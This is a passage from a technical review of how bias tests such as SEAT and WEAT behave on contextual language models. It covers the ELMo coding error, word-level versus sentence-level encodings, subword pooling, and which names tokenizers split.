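The other irregularity is in Tests 3, 4 and 5, which all measure the association between race and pleasantness. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues, 2024) describes Test 4 as having fewer names than Test 3, and Test 5 as having fewer attribute words than Test 4. Smaller word sets make a test less sensitive, so p should rise from one test to the next. With GloVe sentences, p is 0.00001 for Tests 3 and 4 and rises to 0.01 for Test 5. With ELMo, p falls from 1 to 0.97 to 0.0001 for sentences, and from 0.95 to 0.45 to 0.08 for isolated words.

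May and colleagues concluded that ELMo represented similar words in very different ways. An association test depends on each word list standing for one coherent concept, such as pleasantness. If the encoder does not represent the words in a list similarly, a bias found with them may not carry over to other words for the same concept.

May and colleagues offered two possible explanations. The first was that the templates carried more meaning than intended. The code builds sentences such as "A caress is a thing." and "The caresses are here.", which people seldom write. Small differences in how common each template is, or in how it interacts with the inserted word, could make the vectors from one list less similar to each other. The second was that cosine similarity is a poor measure of how similar two texts are in a sentence encoder's representation. Unlike the first explanation, this can also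 explain odd results on isolated words. If it is right, a SEAT score may be a poor guide to how an application built on the encoder treats people, and they suggested measuring bias in the application itself.

Critics have since pursued both points. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026), an audit of embedding models for hiring, criticizes the templates as short and artificial compared with real CVs. Jeliński and colleagues question whether cosine scores can be compared across fine-tuned models.

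### The ELMo error

Because of the error that Husse and Spitz found, ELMo treated each character as a word. "This is Katie." became fourteen "words", including the spaces, instead of four tokens. The error affected both the isolated words and the sentences, so the resulting vectors probably reflected spelling more than meaning.

After fixing the error, Husse and Spitz repeated four of the WEAT tests with sentence vectors:

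| Test | ELMo, 2019 | ELMo, corrected | BERT, 2019 | BERT, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 0.42 | 1.18 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Race, pleasantness | −0.38 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Gender, career | −0.38 | 1.38 | −0.34 | 1.05 |
| Illness, permanence | 0.18 | 0.55 | −0.39 | −0.06 |

All four corrected ELMo scores are significant at 0.01, although Husse and Spitz did not apply the Holm-Bonferroni correction for multiple tests. On gender and career, ELMo's original score went against the stereotype, but its corrected score is not far below GloVe's 1.74. With these corrected scores, ELMo no longer belongs with the encoders that seemed nearly free of bias.

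The coding error did not affect BERT, yet its scores rose by 0.66 on race and 1.39 on career, almost as much as ELMo's, which rose by 0.75 and 1.76. (The 2019 BERT figures here differ from those for the large model and appear to belong to the smaller base version.) Husse and Spitz suggest that BERT's scores changed because they had updated and cleaned the templates and because the model versions differed. The new templates may have raised ELMo's scores too, so the coding error may not explain all of their increase. If the templates did move BERT's career score from −0.34 to 1.05, the choice of templates can greatly change the measured bias.

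The discovery removes two of the 2019 doubts. ELMo's low and negative scores are not evidence about its biases, and its falling p-values on Tests 3 to 5 are no longer evidence that it splits up coherent concepts. Those p-values were also the only irregular results on isolated words that May and colleagues described in detail, so the case for blaming cosine similarity instead of the templates lost its main example. This replication does not show whether ELMo's p-values now rise as they should, because Husse and Spitz did not rerun Tests 4 and 5. They assumed that the results of Test 3 would carry over, but the 2019 irregularity had called that assumption into question.

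### The irregularities that remain

The ELMo error did not affect the contradictory results of BERT, GenSen and GPT on maths and science. Husse and Spitz left out Tests 7 and 8, but *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy, 2021) had already reported results for all five disputed tests on BERT, two of its variants (ALBERT and RoBERTa) and GPT-2. The table shows each model's effect sizes before any debiasing, with an asterisk for p below 0.01.

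| Model | Race, Test 3 | Race, Test 4 | Race, Test 5 | Maths and arts, Test 7 | Science and arts, Test 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 0.778* | 0.901* | 0.887* | −0.124 | 0.783* |
| ALBERT | 1.132* | 0.956* | 1.041* | 0.487* | 0.683* |
| RoBERTa | −0.114 | −0.315 | 0.780* | 0.979* | 0.810* |
| GPT-2 | 0.431* | 0.133 | 0.696* | −0.023 | −0.224 |

BERT again has a significant score on only one of the maths and science tests, but this time it is science. Meade and colleagues used a smaller version of BERT that ignores capital letters, so which test is significant seems to depend on the version of the model. When names replace the male and female terms, the same model scores 0.937 on maths and 0.858 on science. The maths and science words are the same in both versions of each test, so the difference in results must come from the gender terms or from how they fit into the templates.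 ALBERT and RoBERTa have significant scores on both maths and science, so the split in BERT's results is not a general property of sentence vectors.

RoBERTa shows the same odd pattern as ELMo. It has no significant association on Tests 3 and 4 but a large one on Test 5, which has the fewest words. The effect sizes differ as well as the p-values, and the pleasant and unpleasant words change between Tests 4 and 5. May and colleagues' concern about generalising beyond the chosen words therefore still applies without the ELMo evidence.

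Later results also support their refusal to treat a low score as proof of low bias. BERT's 2019 race scores were close to zero, but the later runs give 0.68 and 0.778. Meade and colleagues found no significant association for GPT-2 on any of the six gender tests they ran. They took this as a reason to doubt SEAT, because GPT-2 did favour gender stereotypes on other measures in the same study.

SEAT is still in regular use. *RobustDebias* (2026) includes it among three widely adopted bias measures. *Unified Work Embeddings* (2025), which presents an embedding model for job-related text, tests sentence embeddings and reports a SEAT score of 1.508 for gender associations with engineering and arts, and a non-significant 0.342 on the career test with group terms. It treats the second result as a failure to detect bias, as May and colleagues recommended.

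## The same words measured at the word level and the sentence level

The erratic SEAT scores of 2019 could have come from the word lists, the templates, cosine similarity or the choice of vector. Tan and Celis suspected the choice of vector, so they compared SEAT's sentence-level scores with word-level scores from the same templates. Three years later, Husse and Spitz repeated the comparison on more recent models and added natural sentences. Both studies concluded that sentence-level encodings understate bias, but their results support this much better for natural sentences than for templates.

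### What Tan and Celis counted

Tan and Celis tested ELMo, GPT, two sizes of BERT and two sizes of GPT-2, with averaged GloVe vectors for comparison. They created new tests by recombining existing lists, for example pairing men's and women's names with pleasant and unpleasant words, or European American and African American names with words about competence. Another new test pairs men's and women's names with occupations held mostly by men or mostly by women. Five intersectional tests compare the pleasantness associations of groups defined by race, gender or both, such as European American men and African American women.

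They give the number of tests as 92 per model, but this total counts every encoding separately. It consists of 28 tests on isolated words, 32 on sentence vectors and 32 on the word vectors from the same sentences. Each model therefore provides 32 matched comparisons, and the six contextual models provide 192. In 93 of these, at least one of the two levels gave a significant association at 0.01:

| | Significant at the word level | Not significant at the word level |
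|---|---|---|
| Significant at the sentence level | 35 | 24 |
| Not significant at the sentence level | 34 | 99 |

The two levels agree in 134 of the 192 comparisons, or 70%. If they were unrelated, they would agree in about 55%, given how many cases each detected. A tester who used only sentence vectors would have missed 34 of the 93 cases detected by at least one level, and one who used only word vectors would have missed 24. This is good evidence for Tan and Celis's recommendation to use both encodings.

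Their other claim, that sentence encodings underestimate bias, depends on a 34 to 24 split among 58 cases. If both levels were equally sensitive, each case would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 24% of the time. That calculation assumes the cases are independent, but they aren't. Several race tests share names and attribute words, for instance, and the two GPT-2 models had the same training data. Related cases amount to fewer separate coin tosses, so the evidence is even weaker.

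The count also includes the ELMo runs that the coding error spoiled. Judging by the markings and proportions in the published tables, ELMo accounts for six of the 93 cases: four at the sentence level only, one at the word level only and one at both. Without ELMo, 33 cases appear only at the word level and 20 only at the sentence level. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 10% of the time, so leaving ELMo out helps Tan and Celis's case but doesn't settle it.

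The permutation test is also one-sided. It tests only for association in the stereotyped direction, so a negative score can never be significant, which is why Tan and Celis can remark that none is. On the test of men's and women's competence, the smaller GPT-2 scores 0.52 at the sentence level and −0.94 at the word level. With 128 sentences about names, −0.94 is more than five standard deviations below zero, yet this case is counted as one detected only at the sentence level. A two-sided test would have found an association at both levels, in opposite directions.

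According to the NeurIPS meta-review of Tan and Celis, the reviewers had concerns about the experimental setup and metrics but felt the reply had adequately addressed them.

### Opposite results for gender and race

Counting significant results does not show how far apart two scores are, so it helps to compare effect sizes too. Averages of the published scores show that neither the word level nor the sentence level is consistently more sensitive, even within one model.

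For the base version of BERT, the mean d over the twelve gender comparisons is 0.01 at the sentence level and 0.68 at the word level. This is the pattern Tan and Celis describe. Over the eleven race comparisons, the sentence-level mean is higher, at about 0.8 compared with about 0.3 at the word level. The large version of BERT shows little gender association at either level, but its race means are 0.73 for sentence vectors and 0.11 for word vectors. On Test 4 (race and pleasantness), it scores 1.28 with sentence vectors and −0.03 with word vectors. The larger GPT-2 shows the opposite pattern on the similar Test 3, scoring −0.30 with sentence vectors and 1.22 with word vectors.

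A high score at one level does not prove that level is right, because nobody knows the true strength of a model's racial association. The control tests are more informative, since almost everyone finds musical instruments more pleasant than weapons. On that test, GPT scores 1.37 at the sentence level and only 0.14 at the word level. The smaller GPT-2 scores 0.90 and −0.49, and the larger one 0.65 and 0.13. All three sentence-level scores are significant, so the sentence-level tests detected an ordinary association that the word-level tests missed. In base BERT, the word-level test did better, scoring 0.78 against −0.29 at the sentence level. Tan and Celis left the control tests out of their 93 cases.

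The choice of level can also change what a researcher concludes about the cause of a bias. Tan and Celis counted how often gendered pronouns appeared with stereotyped occupations in the models' training texts. These pairings were rarest in BooksCorpus, a collection of books used to train GPT. GPT also had the smallest word-level score among the BERT and GPT models on the new occupation test, 0.10. Tan and Celis took this as support for the view that bias passes from the training text into the model. At the sentence level, however, GPT scored 1.74 on the same test, the highest of the six contextual models, so a researcher using sentence vectors would not have seen this trend.

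### A second comparison, on five models

Husse and Spitz used eight tests. Five have counterparts in the earlier studies: flowers and insects, race and pleasantness, gender and career, gender and occupations, and illness and permanence. A sixth compares recommended and discouraged ways of describing disability ("a wheelchair user", "a wheelchair bound person") on positive and negative traits. The other two are intersectional and compare European American men's names with African American women's names, using stereotypes about each group as attribute words.

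The models tested were ELMo with the coding error fixed, base BERT, the small GPT-2, and the smallest versions of OPT and BLOOM, both from 2022. OPT and BLOOM are GPT-type models, so their summary token is the last one. The word-level scores below use the average of the vectors for a word's pieces. The table gives the mean effect size over the eight tests, calculated from the published scores, with the sentence level first.

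| Model | Templates, SEAT procedure | Reddit, SEAT procedure | Reddit, CEAT procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 1.27 | 0.38 / 1.03 |
| BERT | 0.28 / 0.85 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.14 / 0.38 |
| GPT-2 | −0.10 / 0.09 | −0.01 / 0.23 | 0.01 / 0.18 |
| OPT | 0.78 / 0.84 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.03 / 0.48 |
| BLOOM | 0.36 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.03 / 0.07 |

Husse and Spitz report that sentence-level encodings gave lower effect sizes and fewer significant results "across all bias tests and methods". That is too strong for templates, where the word-level score is higher in 23 of the 40 comparisons, the sentence-level score is higher in 16, and one is a tie. ELMo's mean scores at the two levels are almost equal, and OPT's are close. BLOOM's sentence-level score is higher in five of the eight tests and larger in absolute value in seven.

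With templates, BERT has the largest gap between word and sentence vectors, but most of that gap comes from the two intersectional tests. On these tests, BERT scores −0.53 and −0.54 with sentence vectors and 1.49 and 1.38 with word vectors. The two tests use the same names, and all the attribute words in one also appear in the other, so the second result nearly repeats the first. Without these two tests, BERT's means are 0.56 for sentence vectors and 0.66 for word vectors.

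The claim about significance also has exceptions. ELMo's scores are all significant at both levels. On flowers and insects, all five models have significant sentence-level scores, but BLOOM's word-level score is not significant. BLOOM scores 0.68 with sentence vectors and 0.16 with word vectors, so in this case the word-level test did not detect the obvious association.

### How well the two studies agree

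Both studies include base BERT, the small GPT-2 and five of the same tests, so comparing them can show which level gives more repeatable results. The averages below cover the race, career, occupations and illness tests and leave out the flowers and insects control. Husse and Spitz had cleaned the templates, so the two sets were not identical. They also averaged the pieces of split words, whereas Tan and Celis used the first piece.

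BERT's word-level scores hardly changed between the two studies, differing by 0.11 on average, but its sentence-level scores differed by 0.67. On the career test, Tan and Celis found −0.74 for sentences and 0.67 for words, while Husse and Spitz found 1.05 for sentences and 0.47 for words. The earlier study suggests that the sentence vector hides BERT's career stereotype, but the later one suggests that it shows the stereotype more clearly than the word vector does.

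For BERT, then, steadier scores are a better argument for word vectors than higher scores. This argument does not extend to GPT-2, whose scores differed by about 0.6 at the sentence level and 0.7 at the word level. Husse and Spitz could attribute the change in GPT-2's word-level scores only to the templates or the model version. Four tests on two models are also limited evidence for a general rule.

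### From templates to Reddit comments

The difference is much clearer in natural sentences. With Reddit comments and the CEAT procedure, the word-level score is higher in 33 of 40 comparisons, the sentence-level score is higher in five, and two are ties. The mean score is lower at the sentence level in all five models. Statistical significance is of little use here, since even negligible CEAT scores can be significant.

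The control test on flowers and insects shows that sentence vectors lose sensitivity on Reddit text. OPT's score is 0.70 with word vectors and 0.10 with sentence vectors, and BERT's falls from 0.72 to 0.31. The same models strongly preferred flowers when the sentence vectors came from templates, with scores of 1.37 for OPT and 0.93 for BERT. A low sentence-level score on Reddit text is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a social bias.

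ELMo's mean effect size falls from 1.03 at the word level to 0.38, or 37% of the word-level value. The dilution formula predicts a similar drop for averaged vectors when the context differs from one name to the next. If each context word varies as much along the attribute axis as the tested words do, averaging over CEAT's nine-word window should cut the effect size to a third.

The match is suggestive but partly luck. The ratio for individual tests ranges from 16% on one of the intersectional tests to 60% on the disability test. The formula allows for such differences, because context words can vary a lot along one attribute axis and little along another. But this also means there was no strong reason to expect the equal-variance assumption to fit the average. The simple version of the formula also leaves out the fact that ELMo's word vectors already contain some context.

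The SEAT procedure gives a different ratio on Reddit comments, with ELMo's mean falling by about half, from 1.27 to 0.65. The difference is probably due to how the two procedures treat attribute words. CEAT picks one sentence for each attribute word in every draw, so the context around words such as "salary" and "wedding" also adds noise. Husse and Spitz used 1,000 sentences per word for SEAT, enough to average out most of that noise. SEAT is the fairer test of the formula, which assumes a fixed attribute axis, and it shows a smaller loss than a fall to a third. However, Husse and Spitz describe the nine-word window only for CEAT, so the sentences in the two procedures may also have differed in length.

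BERT's mean falls to 38% of its word-level value under CEAT, almost the same as ELMo's, but this does not support the formula, which does not cover summary tokens such as CLS. The other models with summary tokens show how different the outcome can be: the ratio is about 4% for GPT-2 and 6% for OPT. (BLOOM's word-level mean is too close to zero for a useful ratio.)

The position of the last token may explain why OPT's sentence-level score persists in templates but almost disappears on Reddit, though neither study tested this. GPT-type models learn to predict the next word, so the vector at the last token mainly serves to predict what follows. In a template, that token comes at the end of the same short frame for every name. In a Reddit window, it can be any word, often several words after the name, and predicting the next word may have little to do with the name.

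The change of context also affects each model's word vectors differently. Under the SEAT procedure, BERT's word-level mean falls from 0.85 in templates to 0.57 on Reddit and OPT's from 0.84 to 0.67, while ELMo's rises from 0.96 to 1.27. Husse and Spitz observe that templates tend to give larger effects in models that make more use of context, but that Reddit comments give more significant results, especially at the word level. They suggest that real text has nuances that help detect subtler biases.

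Sample size is a simpler explanation for the extra significant results. If the code treats each Reddit sentence as a separate item, as it does with templates, a test with eight names in each list has 16,000 items. An effect size of 0.04 would then be significant at the 0.01 level. So the Reddit scores can be smaller and more often significant without revealing any additional bias.

Husse and Spitz also recommend word-level encodings because the word lists come from WEAT, which measured words, and a word's own vector is the closest equivalent in a contextual model. This argument holds even where the two levels give similar scores.

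### Whether the levels rank the tests in the same order

Two encodings could give scores of different sizes and still rank the same associations in a model as strongest. Husse and Spitz checked this by correlating the sentence-level and word-level scores over the eight tests, using templates. The correlation was 0.84 for ELMo, 0.79 for OPT, 0.77 for GPT-2 and 0.58 for BLOOM, but −0.44 for BERT. They called the mixed results unexpected because the two methods are so similar.

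Eight tests are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.97 for ELMo and from −0.87 to 0.38 for BERT, so BERT's negative value is compatible with a modest positive correlation. BERT's negative value also depends on the two intersectional tests discussed above, and without them its correlation is 0.43. With Reddit comments and the CEAT procedure, the correlation over all eight tests is 0.52 for BERT and 0.67 for ELMo. BERT's sentence vectors differ sharply from the word vectors on one intersectional stereotype when the names appear in templates, but they do not generally reverse the order of its word-level associations.

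Husse and Spitz also calculated the correlations using only significant scores. OPT's fell from 0.79 to −0.21 and BERT's from −0.44 to −0.56, while GPT-2 and BLOOM had too few scores left. These values are hard to interpret, since dropping the nonsignificant scores leaves even fewer tests and removes much of the variation that a correlation measures.

In BERT, word-level scores from templates correlate at 0.62 with standard CEAT scores, which also use word vectors but take them from Reddit comments. Sentence-level scores from the templates correlate at 0.02. OPT shows a similar gap, 0.54 against 0.12. In ELMo and BLOOM, though, the sentence-level scores correlate slightly better with CEAT than the word-level ones (0.86 against 0.79, and 0.82 against 0.75), and in GPT-2 both correlations are close to zero. A tester who wants template results that carry over to natural text therefore has some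 reason to prefer the word vector for BERT and OPT.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The comparison is now easy to repeat because Puttick and colleagues' testing toolkit offers both the CLS vector and the tested word's own vector. But the relevant studies from 2025 and 2026 either change something besides the encoding level, leave out one of the levels, or measure something other than social bias.

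*Unified Work Embeddings* comes closest. On the career test with group terms, its averaged token vectors score 0.342, which is not significant. Three other versions of the model keep the tokens separate on at least one side when they compare two texts. One of them, MaxSim, matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, and the remaining two spread the match over several tokens. These versions score between 0.389 and 0.503 on the same sentences, all significant. The difference disappears on the test with engineering and arts job titles, where averaged vectors score 1.508 and the other versions score between 1.479 and 1.556.

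The career result fits the idea that averaging hides a weak association, but the evidence is thin. The lowest of the three significant scores is only 0.047 above the non-significant one. The versions also come from separate training runs, so the models differ in more than how they compare texts. None of them isolates the tested word's vector, because they match every token in the sentence.

Jeliński and colleagues tried three sentence-level encodings on Llama: the mean of the token vectors, their maximum and the last token. The choice made little difference to how accurately the SEAT-style baseline identified models that had become more biased. It scored 0.778 with the mean, 0.791 with the maximum and 0.760 with the last token. The anchor method's score changed more, falling from 0.964 with the mean to 0.882 with either of the others. The study did not include a word-level encoding, so its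 results cannot show whether the baseline's weakness comes from using sentence vectors.

Sentence-level encodings can give large scores when the whole text carries the association. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to job titles and job descriptions with two embedding models, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. Postings written in an agentic style, which stresses traits such as ambition, lie closer to the male attribute words than postings in a communal style, which stresses cooperation and care, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45. In the dilution formula, averaging can add to this gap because the context differs systematically between the two groups of postings, unlike the context around a name in an arbitrary Reddit comment.

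Two studies outside bias research compare the levels directly. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) puts words into the template "This is a {word}." and compares vectors from the word's own tokens with an average over the whole sentence. Averaging the word's own tokens gave the most consistent results across models and templates. *Modeling semantic association in self-paced reading with language model embeddings* (2026) uses vectors to estimate how closely a word is related to its context, and relates this estimate to the N400, a brain response to words. The estimated effect was positive with sentence embeddings and negative with word embeddings. The statistical evidence for both effects was weak, and the word embeddings were static, so the level may not be the reason the signs differ.

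Word-level encodings also have a weakness, because they may not reflect what the sentence says about the word. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, trained a Dutch BERT model from scratch and examined the vectors of occupation words in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). They fitted a boundary between the vectors of male and female words taken from natural text and checked whether each occupation's vector fell on the side that matched the pronoun. The vectors matched far more often for stereotypical pairings than for counter-stereotypical ones. Even with a female pronoun, the generic forms of occupation words tended to fall on the male side.

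Klein and colleagues, like Tan and Celis, say they look at the word alone because the rest of the sentence can mask a bias. Their results suggest that the word's vector can also retain a stereotype that the sentence contradicts. This is useful for testing what a model associates with plumbers by default, but it is a drawback for testing how the model represents a particular plumber, because the vector may reflect the occupation's usual associations more than the woman the sentence describes.

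## Which part of a split word to use

If a model's tokenizer splits a word, the model computes a vector for each piece, and the tester needs a rule for getting a single word-level encoding from them.

*Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives the example of "Emily", which a tokenizer may keep as one token, and "Emilee", which it may split into "Emi" and "lee". The first-piece rule represents Emilee by the vector at "Emi", the last-piece rule by the vector at "lee", and the average rule by the mean of the two. For Emily, all three rules return the same vector. Joining the pieces' vectors end to end would keep all the information, but a name with more pieces would have a longer list of numbers, and cosine similarity requires lists of equal length. For this reason, *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and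 Caliskan, 2021) averages the pieces' vectors in its bias tests.

### Why the rule often makes little difference

Husse and Spitz tried all three rules on their four models that use subwords and concluded that the choice does not seem to affect the biases detected. For example, in their template-based tests, BERT scores 1.08 on flowers and insects with the average, 0.88 with the first piece and 0.94 with the last. On gender and career, the scores are 0.47, 0.46 and 0.48.

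The career scores have almost no room to differ, because the rule only affects words that the tokenizer splits. When Husse and Spitz cut their word lists down to words in BERT's vocabulary, the career test lost nothing, so all its names are whole tokens. (They made that cut for the version of BERT that ignores capital letters, while the scores come from the version that distinguishes them. Since the three scores are not quite identical, the second version probably splits at least one word.)

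The flowers and insects test lost at least a third of its words in the same cut, yet its scores differ by only 0.2. BERT uses context from both sides, so the vectors at "Emi" and "lee" each include information from the other piece, and either can represent the whole name.

### Exceptions in the same results

The table shows six of the eight tests in templates, giving results for the average of a word's pieces, then the first piece, then the last. The bottom two rows give mean differences over all eight tests, calculated from the published scores.

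| Test | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.08 / 0.88 / 0.94 | 0.74 / 0.50 / 0.47 | 1.26 / 0.64 / 1.45 | 0.16 / −0.08 / 0.18 |
| Gender and career | 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.12 / 0.23 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.85 / 1.02 | −0.02 / 0.06 / −0.05 |
| Gender and occupations | 1.03 / 0.97 / 1.11 | 0.15 / −0.06 / 0.32 | 0.88 / 0.13 / 1.23 | −0.09 / 0.00 / −0.21 |
| Disability | 0.08 / −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.76 / −0.73 | 0.55 / 0.79 / 0.03 | 0.50 / 0.59 / −0.64 |
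| Intersectional, longer word lists | 1.49 / 1.36 / 0.09 | −0.52 / 0.83 / −0.28 | 1.16 / 1.55 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 1.47 / −0.05 |
| Intersectional, shorter word lists | 1.38 / 1.39 / 1.66 | −0.88 / 0.09 / −0.54 | 1.06 / 1.02 / 1.03 | 0.41 / 1.11 / −0.22 |
| Mean difference, first and last piece | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Mean difference, sentence vector and averaged word vector | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

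For BERT, the choice of piece hardly matters except on the intersectional tests. Without the 0.09, the mean difference between first and last piece is 0.12, far less than the difference between sentence and word vectors. For the three GPT-type models, the choice between first and last piece changes the template scores more than the encoding level does. These effects go in both directions, so someone looking for a rule that generally yields more bias could easily miss them.

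BERT's 0.09 is hard to explain. The other intersectional test uses the same names, yet the last piece gives the highest score there, 1.66, so the extra attribute words must contribute to the 0.09. In Reddit comments the order changes again. On the test with the longer lists, BERT scores 0.89 with the last piece, 0.54 with the average and 0.17 with the first.

### Pieces computed before the rest of the word

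GPT-type models have a more basic problem with the first piece, because each token's vector depends only on that token and those before it. *Nichelle and Nancy* (An and Rudinger, 2023) notes that BERT keeps "Nancy" whole, while GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into "N" and "ancy". GPT-2 computes the vector at "N" without any information about "ancy", so in a given template that vector is the same for every name whose first piece is "N". A test that uses the first piece therefore measures the associations of the letter "N". The vector at the last piece can reflect the whole name, because it depends on all the pieces.

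The control test on flowers and insects fits this account. In Reddit comments, OPT scores 0.92 with the last piece and 0.24 with the first. GPT-2 scores 0.12 and 0.01, and BLOOM scores 0.07 and 0.05. OPT's occupation score in templates is 1.23 with the last piece and 0.13 with the first, which may have the same cause.

Fragments can also produce high scores. On the intersectional test with the longer lists, all three GPT-type models score highest with the first piece. Limiting the test's lists to words in BERT's vocabulary left no usable words, presumably because the vocabulary contains none of the African American women's names, such as Lakisha and Tanisha, and the two lists must be the same length. If the GPT-type tokenizers also split most of these names but keep men's names such as Andrew and Frank whole, the first-piece rule compares fragments with complete names.

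The attribute words associated with African American women include "unfeminine" and "unrefined", which are probably rare enough for a tokenizer to split as well. Wolfe and Caliskan cite earlier work showing that rare and common words can occupy separate regions of the vector space. Fragments of names may therefore lie close to fragments of attribute words for reasons unrelated to meaning, which would raise the score even without a stereotype. Husse and Spitz did not test this possible explanation.

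### Phrases treated as long words

The same problem is worse in the disability test because all its targets are phrases, such as the recommended "a person with epilepsy" and the discouraged "an epileptic person". If the code treats each phrase as one long word, the first piece of each phrase is the article.

All 23 recommended phrases begin with "a". Of the 23 discouraged phrases, 18 begin with "a", four with "an" and one with "the". In a GPT-type model, every phrase that begins with "a" therefore gets the same association score within a template, and only the five that begin with "an" or "the" can score differently.

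That is enough to produce a large effect size. If those five phrases all score lower than the rest by the same amount, δ, the gap between the group means is 5δ/23, or 0.217δ. The standard deviation over all 46 phrases is 0.311δ, so d is about 0.70 however small δ is. The published first-piece scores are 0.76 for GPT-2, 0.79 for OPT and 0.59 for BLOOM. Under these assumptions, articles alone can't fully explain the GPT-2 and OPT scores, but most of the apparent bias could come from the difference between "a" and "an".

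Using the last piece introduces another grammatical difference. Of the recommended phrases, 18 begin with "a person", and most of these end with a condition, such as "depression" or "epilepsy". Thirteen of the discouraged phrases end with "person". The last-piece rule therefore largely compares vectors for conditions with vectors at the word "person". If conditions lie closer to negative traits, the recommended phrases will look worse, which may be why GPT-2's score falls to −0.73 and BLOOM's to −0.64. BERT stays close to zero under all three rules, as expected, because every piece in BERT can reflect the whole phrase.

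### Conflicting accounts of one test

Tan and Celis report using the first piece of a split word, whereas Husse and Spitz list the last piece for them.

Tan and Celis's description of their own method is the better evidence, and the scores weakly support it. On the race, career, occupation and illness tests, their GPT-2 scores differ from Husse and Spitz's by an average of 0.48 when Husse and Spitz use the first piece of a split word, 0.60 when they use the last and 0.67 when they average the pieces. For BERT, the differences are 0.09, 0.13 and 0.11. The pooling rule may therefore explain part of the GPT-2 discrepancy that Husse and Spitz attribute to the templates or the model version.

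### Grammatical endings and names

The choice of piece has a much clearer effect on grammatical information. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared nine pooling rules in nine languages. The study trained small classifiers on word vectors from two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to measure how well each rule preserved the information needed for three kinds of task.

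Accuracy in identifying the case of Finnish nouns with mBERT was 33.0% using the first piece and 90.7% using the last. Finnish marks case at the end of the word, so the last piece usually contains it. The effect was smaller for part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, but in Korean mBERT's accuracy still rose from 84.8% with the first piece to 93.6% with the last. The choice of piece made little difference to recognising the names of people, places and organisations. In English, mBERT scored 91.0 with the first piece and 90.7 with the last.

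The tokenizers also split English words less often (mBERT's split 14% of the English words and 67% of the Finnish ones), so the choice of which part to use affected fewer words in English. That choice can affect a bias test more than the English average suggests, because one of the test's lists may consist almost entirely of names that the tokenizer splits. A bias test based on cosine similarity also uses the whole vector, whereas a classifier can learn to ignore the irrelevant parts.

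Ács and colleagues also found that the gap between the first and last pieces was smaller in higher layers. This may help explain why BERT's bias scores were mostly stable, since Husse and Spitz took its vectors from the top layer. But both multilingual models that Ács and colleagues tested use context from both sides, so their study does not cover the problem with first pieces in GPT-type models.

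### Whose names the tokenizer splits

Tokenizers split some groups' names far more often than others'. Wolfe and Caliskan labelled 3,757 US first names by the race and gender of most people who have them. BERT's tokenizer kept 61.9% of white men's names whole, 56.3% of Black men's, 30.8% of white women's and 8.1% of Black women's. Frequency is a large part of the reason, since the rank correlation between a name's frequency in BERT's training text and whether the tokenizer kept it whole was 0.835.

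Newer tokenizers have not removed the difference. Nayeem and Rafiei checked whether at least one of 12 such tokenizers kept a name whole. Among 7,469 of the more common names, at least one did so for 64.8% of the names associated with white men and 12.1% of those associated with Black women. Even with name frequency and length held constant, the odds that a name associated with Black people was kept whole were still 0.42 times the odds for a name associated with white people.

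A test that compares white and Black names therefore also compares names that the tokeniser more often keeps whole with names that it more often splits. Tokenisation is a confound if splitting, or something correlated with it, changes how the model represents a name.

An and Rudinger looked for such an effect in BERT's behaviour. They fine-tuned the model to answer multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations, then inserted 686 names into the questions. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose wrong answers containing particular words, such as "violent". These patterns of error differed between whole and split names from the same race and gender. They also differed between racial groups when all the names were whole, so tokenisation doesn't fully explain the racial differences. The patterns were weaker in RoBERTa and GPT-2.

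Nayeem and Rafiei controlled for more of the differences between names. They formed 200 pairs of one whole name and one split name, matched by race, gender, frequency and length. They used the vectors in one of the model's intermediate layers to estimate how likely the model was to choose various adjectives in a given scenario. Whole names scored higher on promise for a fellowship and competence for a job, but also on concern in a medical assessment, so they did not attract only favourable words. The differences were largest in Qwen, small in Llama and inconsistent in Ministral. They could not observe how often each name appeared in the models' training text, so splitting may partly be a sign that the model was less familiar with a name.

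Wolfe and Caliskan's bias scores raise the same difficulty for WEAT. In BERT, rarer non-white names were less closely associated with pleasant words. The rank correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.492 with 25 words in each attribute list but −0.021 with eight, so the result depends heavily on the words chosen. Among women's names, the more common ones had the stronger association with family rather than career (a correlation of −0.553 between frequency and the career score). Wolfe and Caliskan averaged the pieces of split names, so averaging does not remove the link between frequency and the score.

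Leaving out split words can change a test's result more than switching the pooling rule. On the race test with Reddit comments and the CEAT procedure, BERT scores 0.20 when a split word's pieces are averaged, 0.22 with only the first piece and 0.15 with only the last. When Husse and Spitz kept only words in BERT's vocabulary, the score fell from 0.20 to −0.17. The result therefore depends on which names the tokenizer keeps whole, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the shorter lists also contain more familiar names.

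A tester who uses only names that the tokenizer leaves whole doesn't have to choose how to pool the pieces, but excludes most of the names associated with Black women. Matching the two name lists for frequency and number of pieces would keep more of those names. With GPT-type models, the tester would still need to avoid representing a split name by its first piece alone.

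## How templates and the shape of the vector space change the score

Swapping the template "This is ___." for "That is ___." should not change a bias score. Features of a model's vector space that are unrelated to men, women or careers should not affect it either. In 2019, May and colleagues suspected that both their templates and cosine similarity were distorting their results. Later researchers tested these suspicions by changing something that should be irrelevant and checking whether the score changed.

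### Empty templates that disagree

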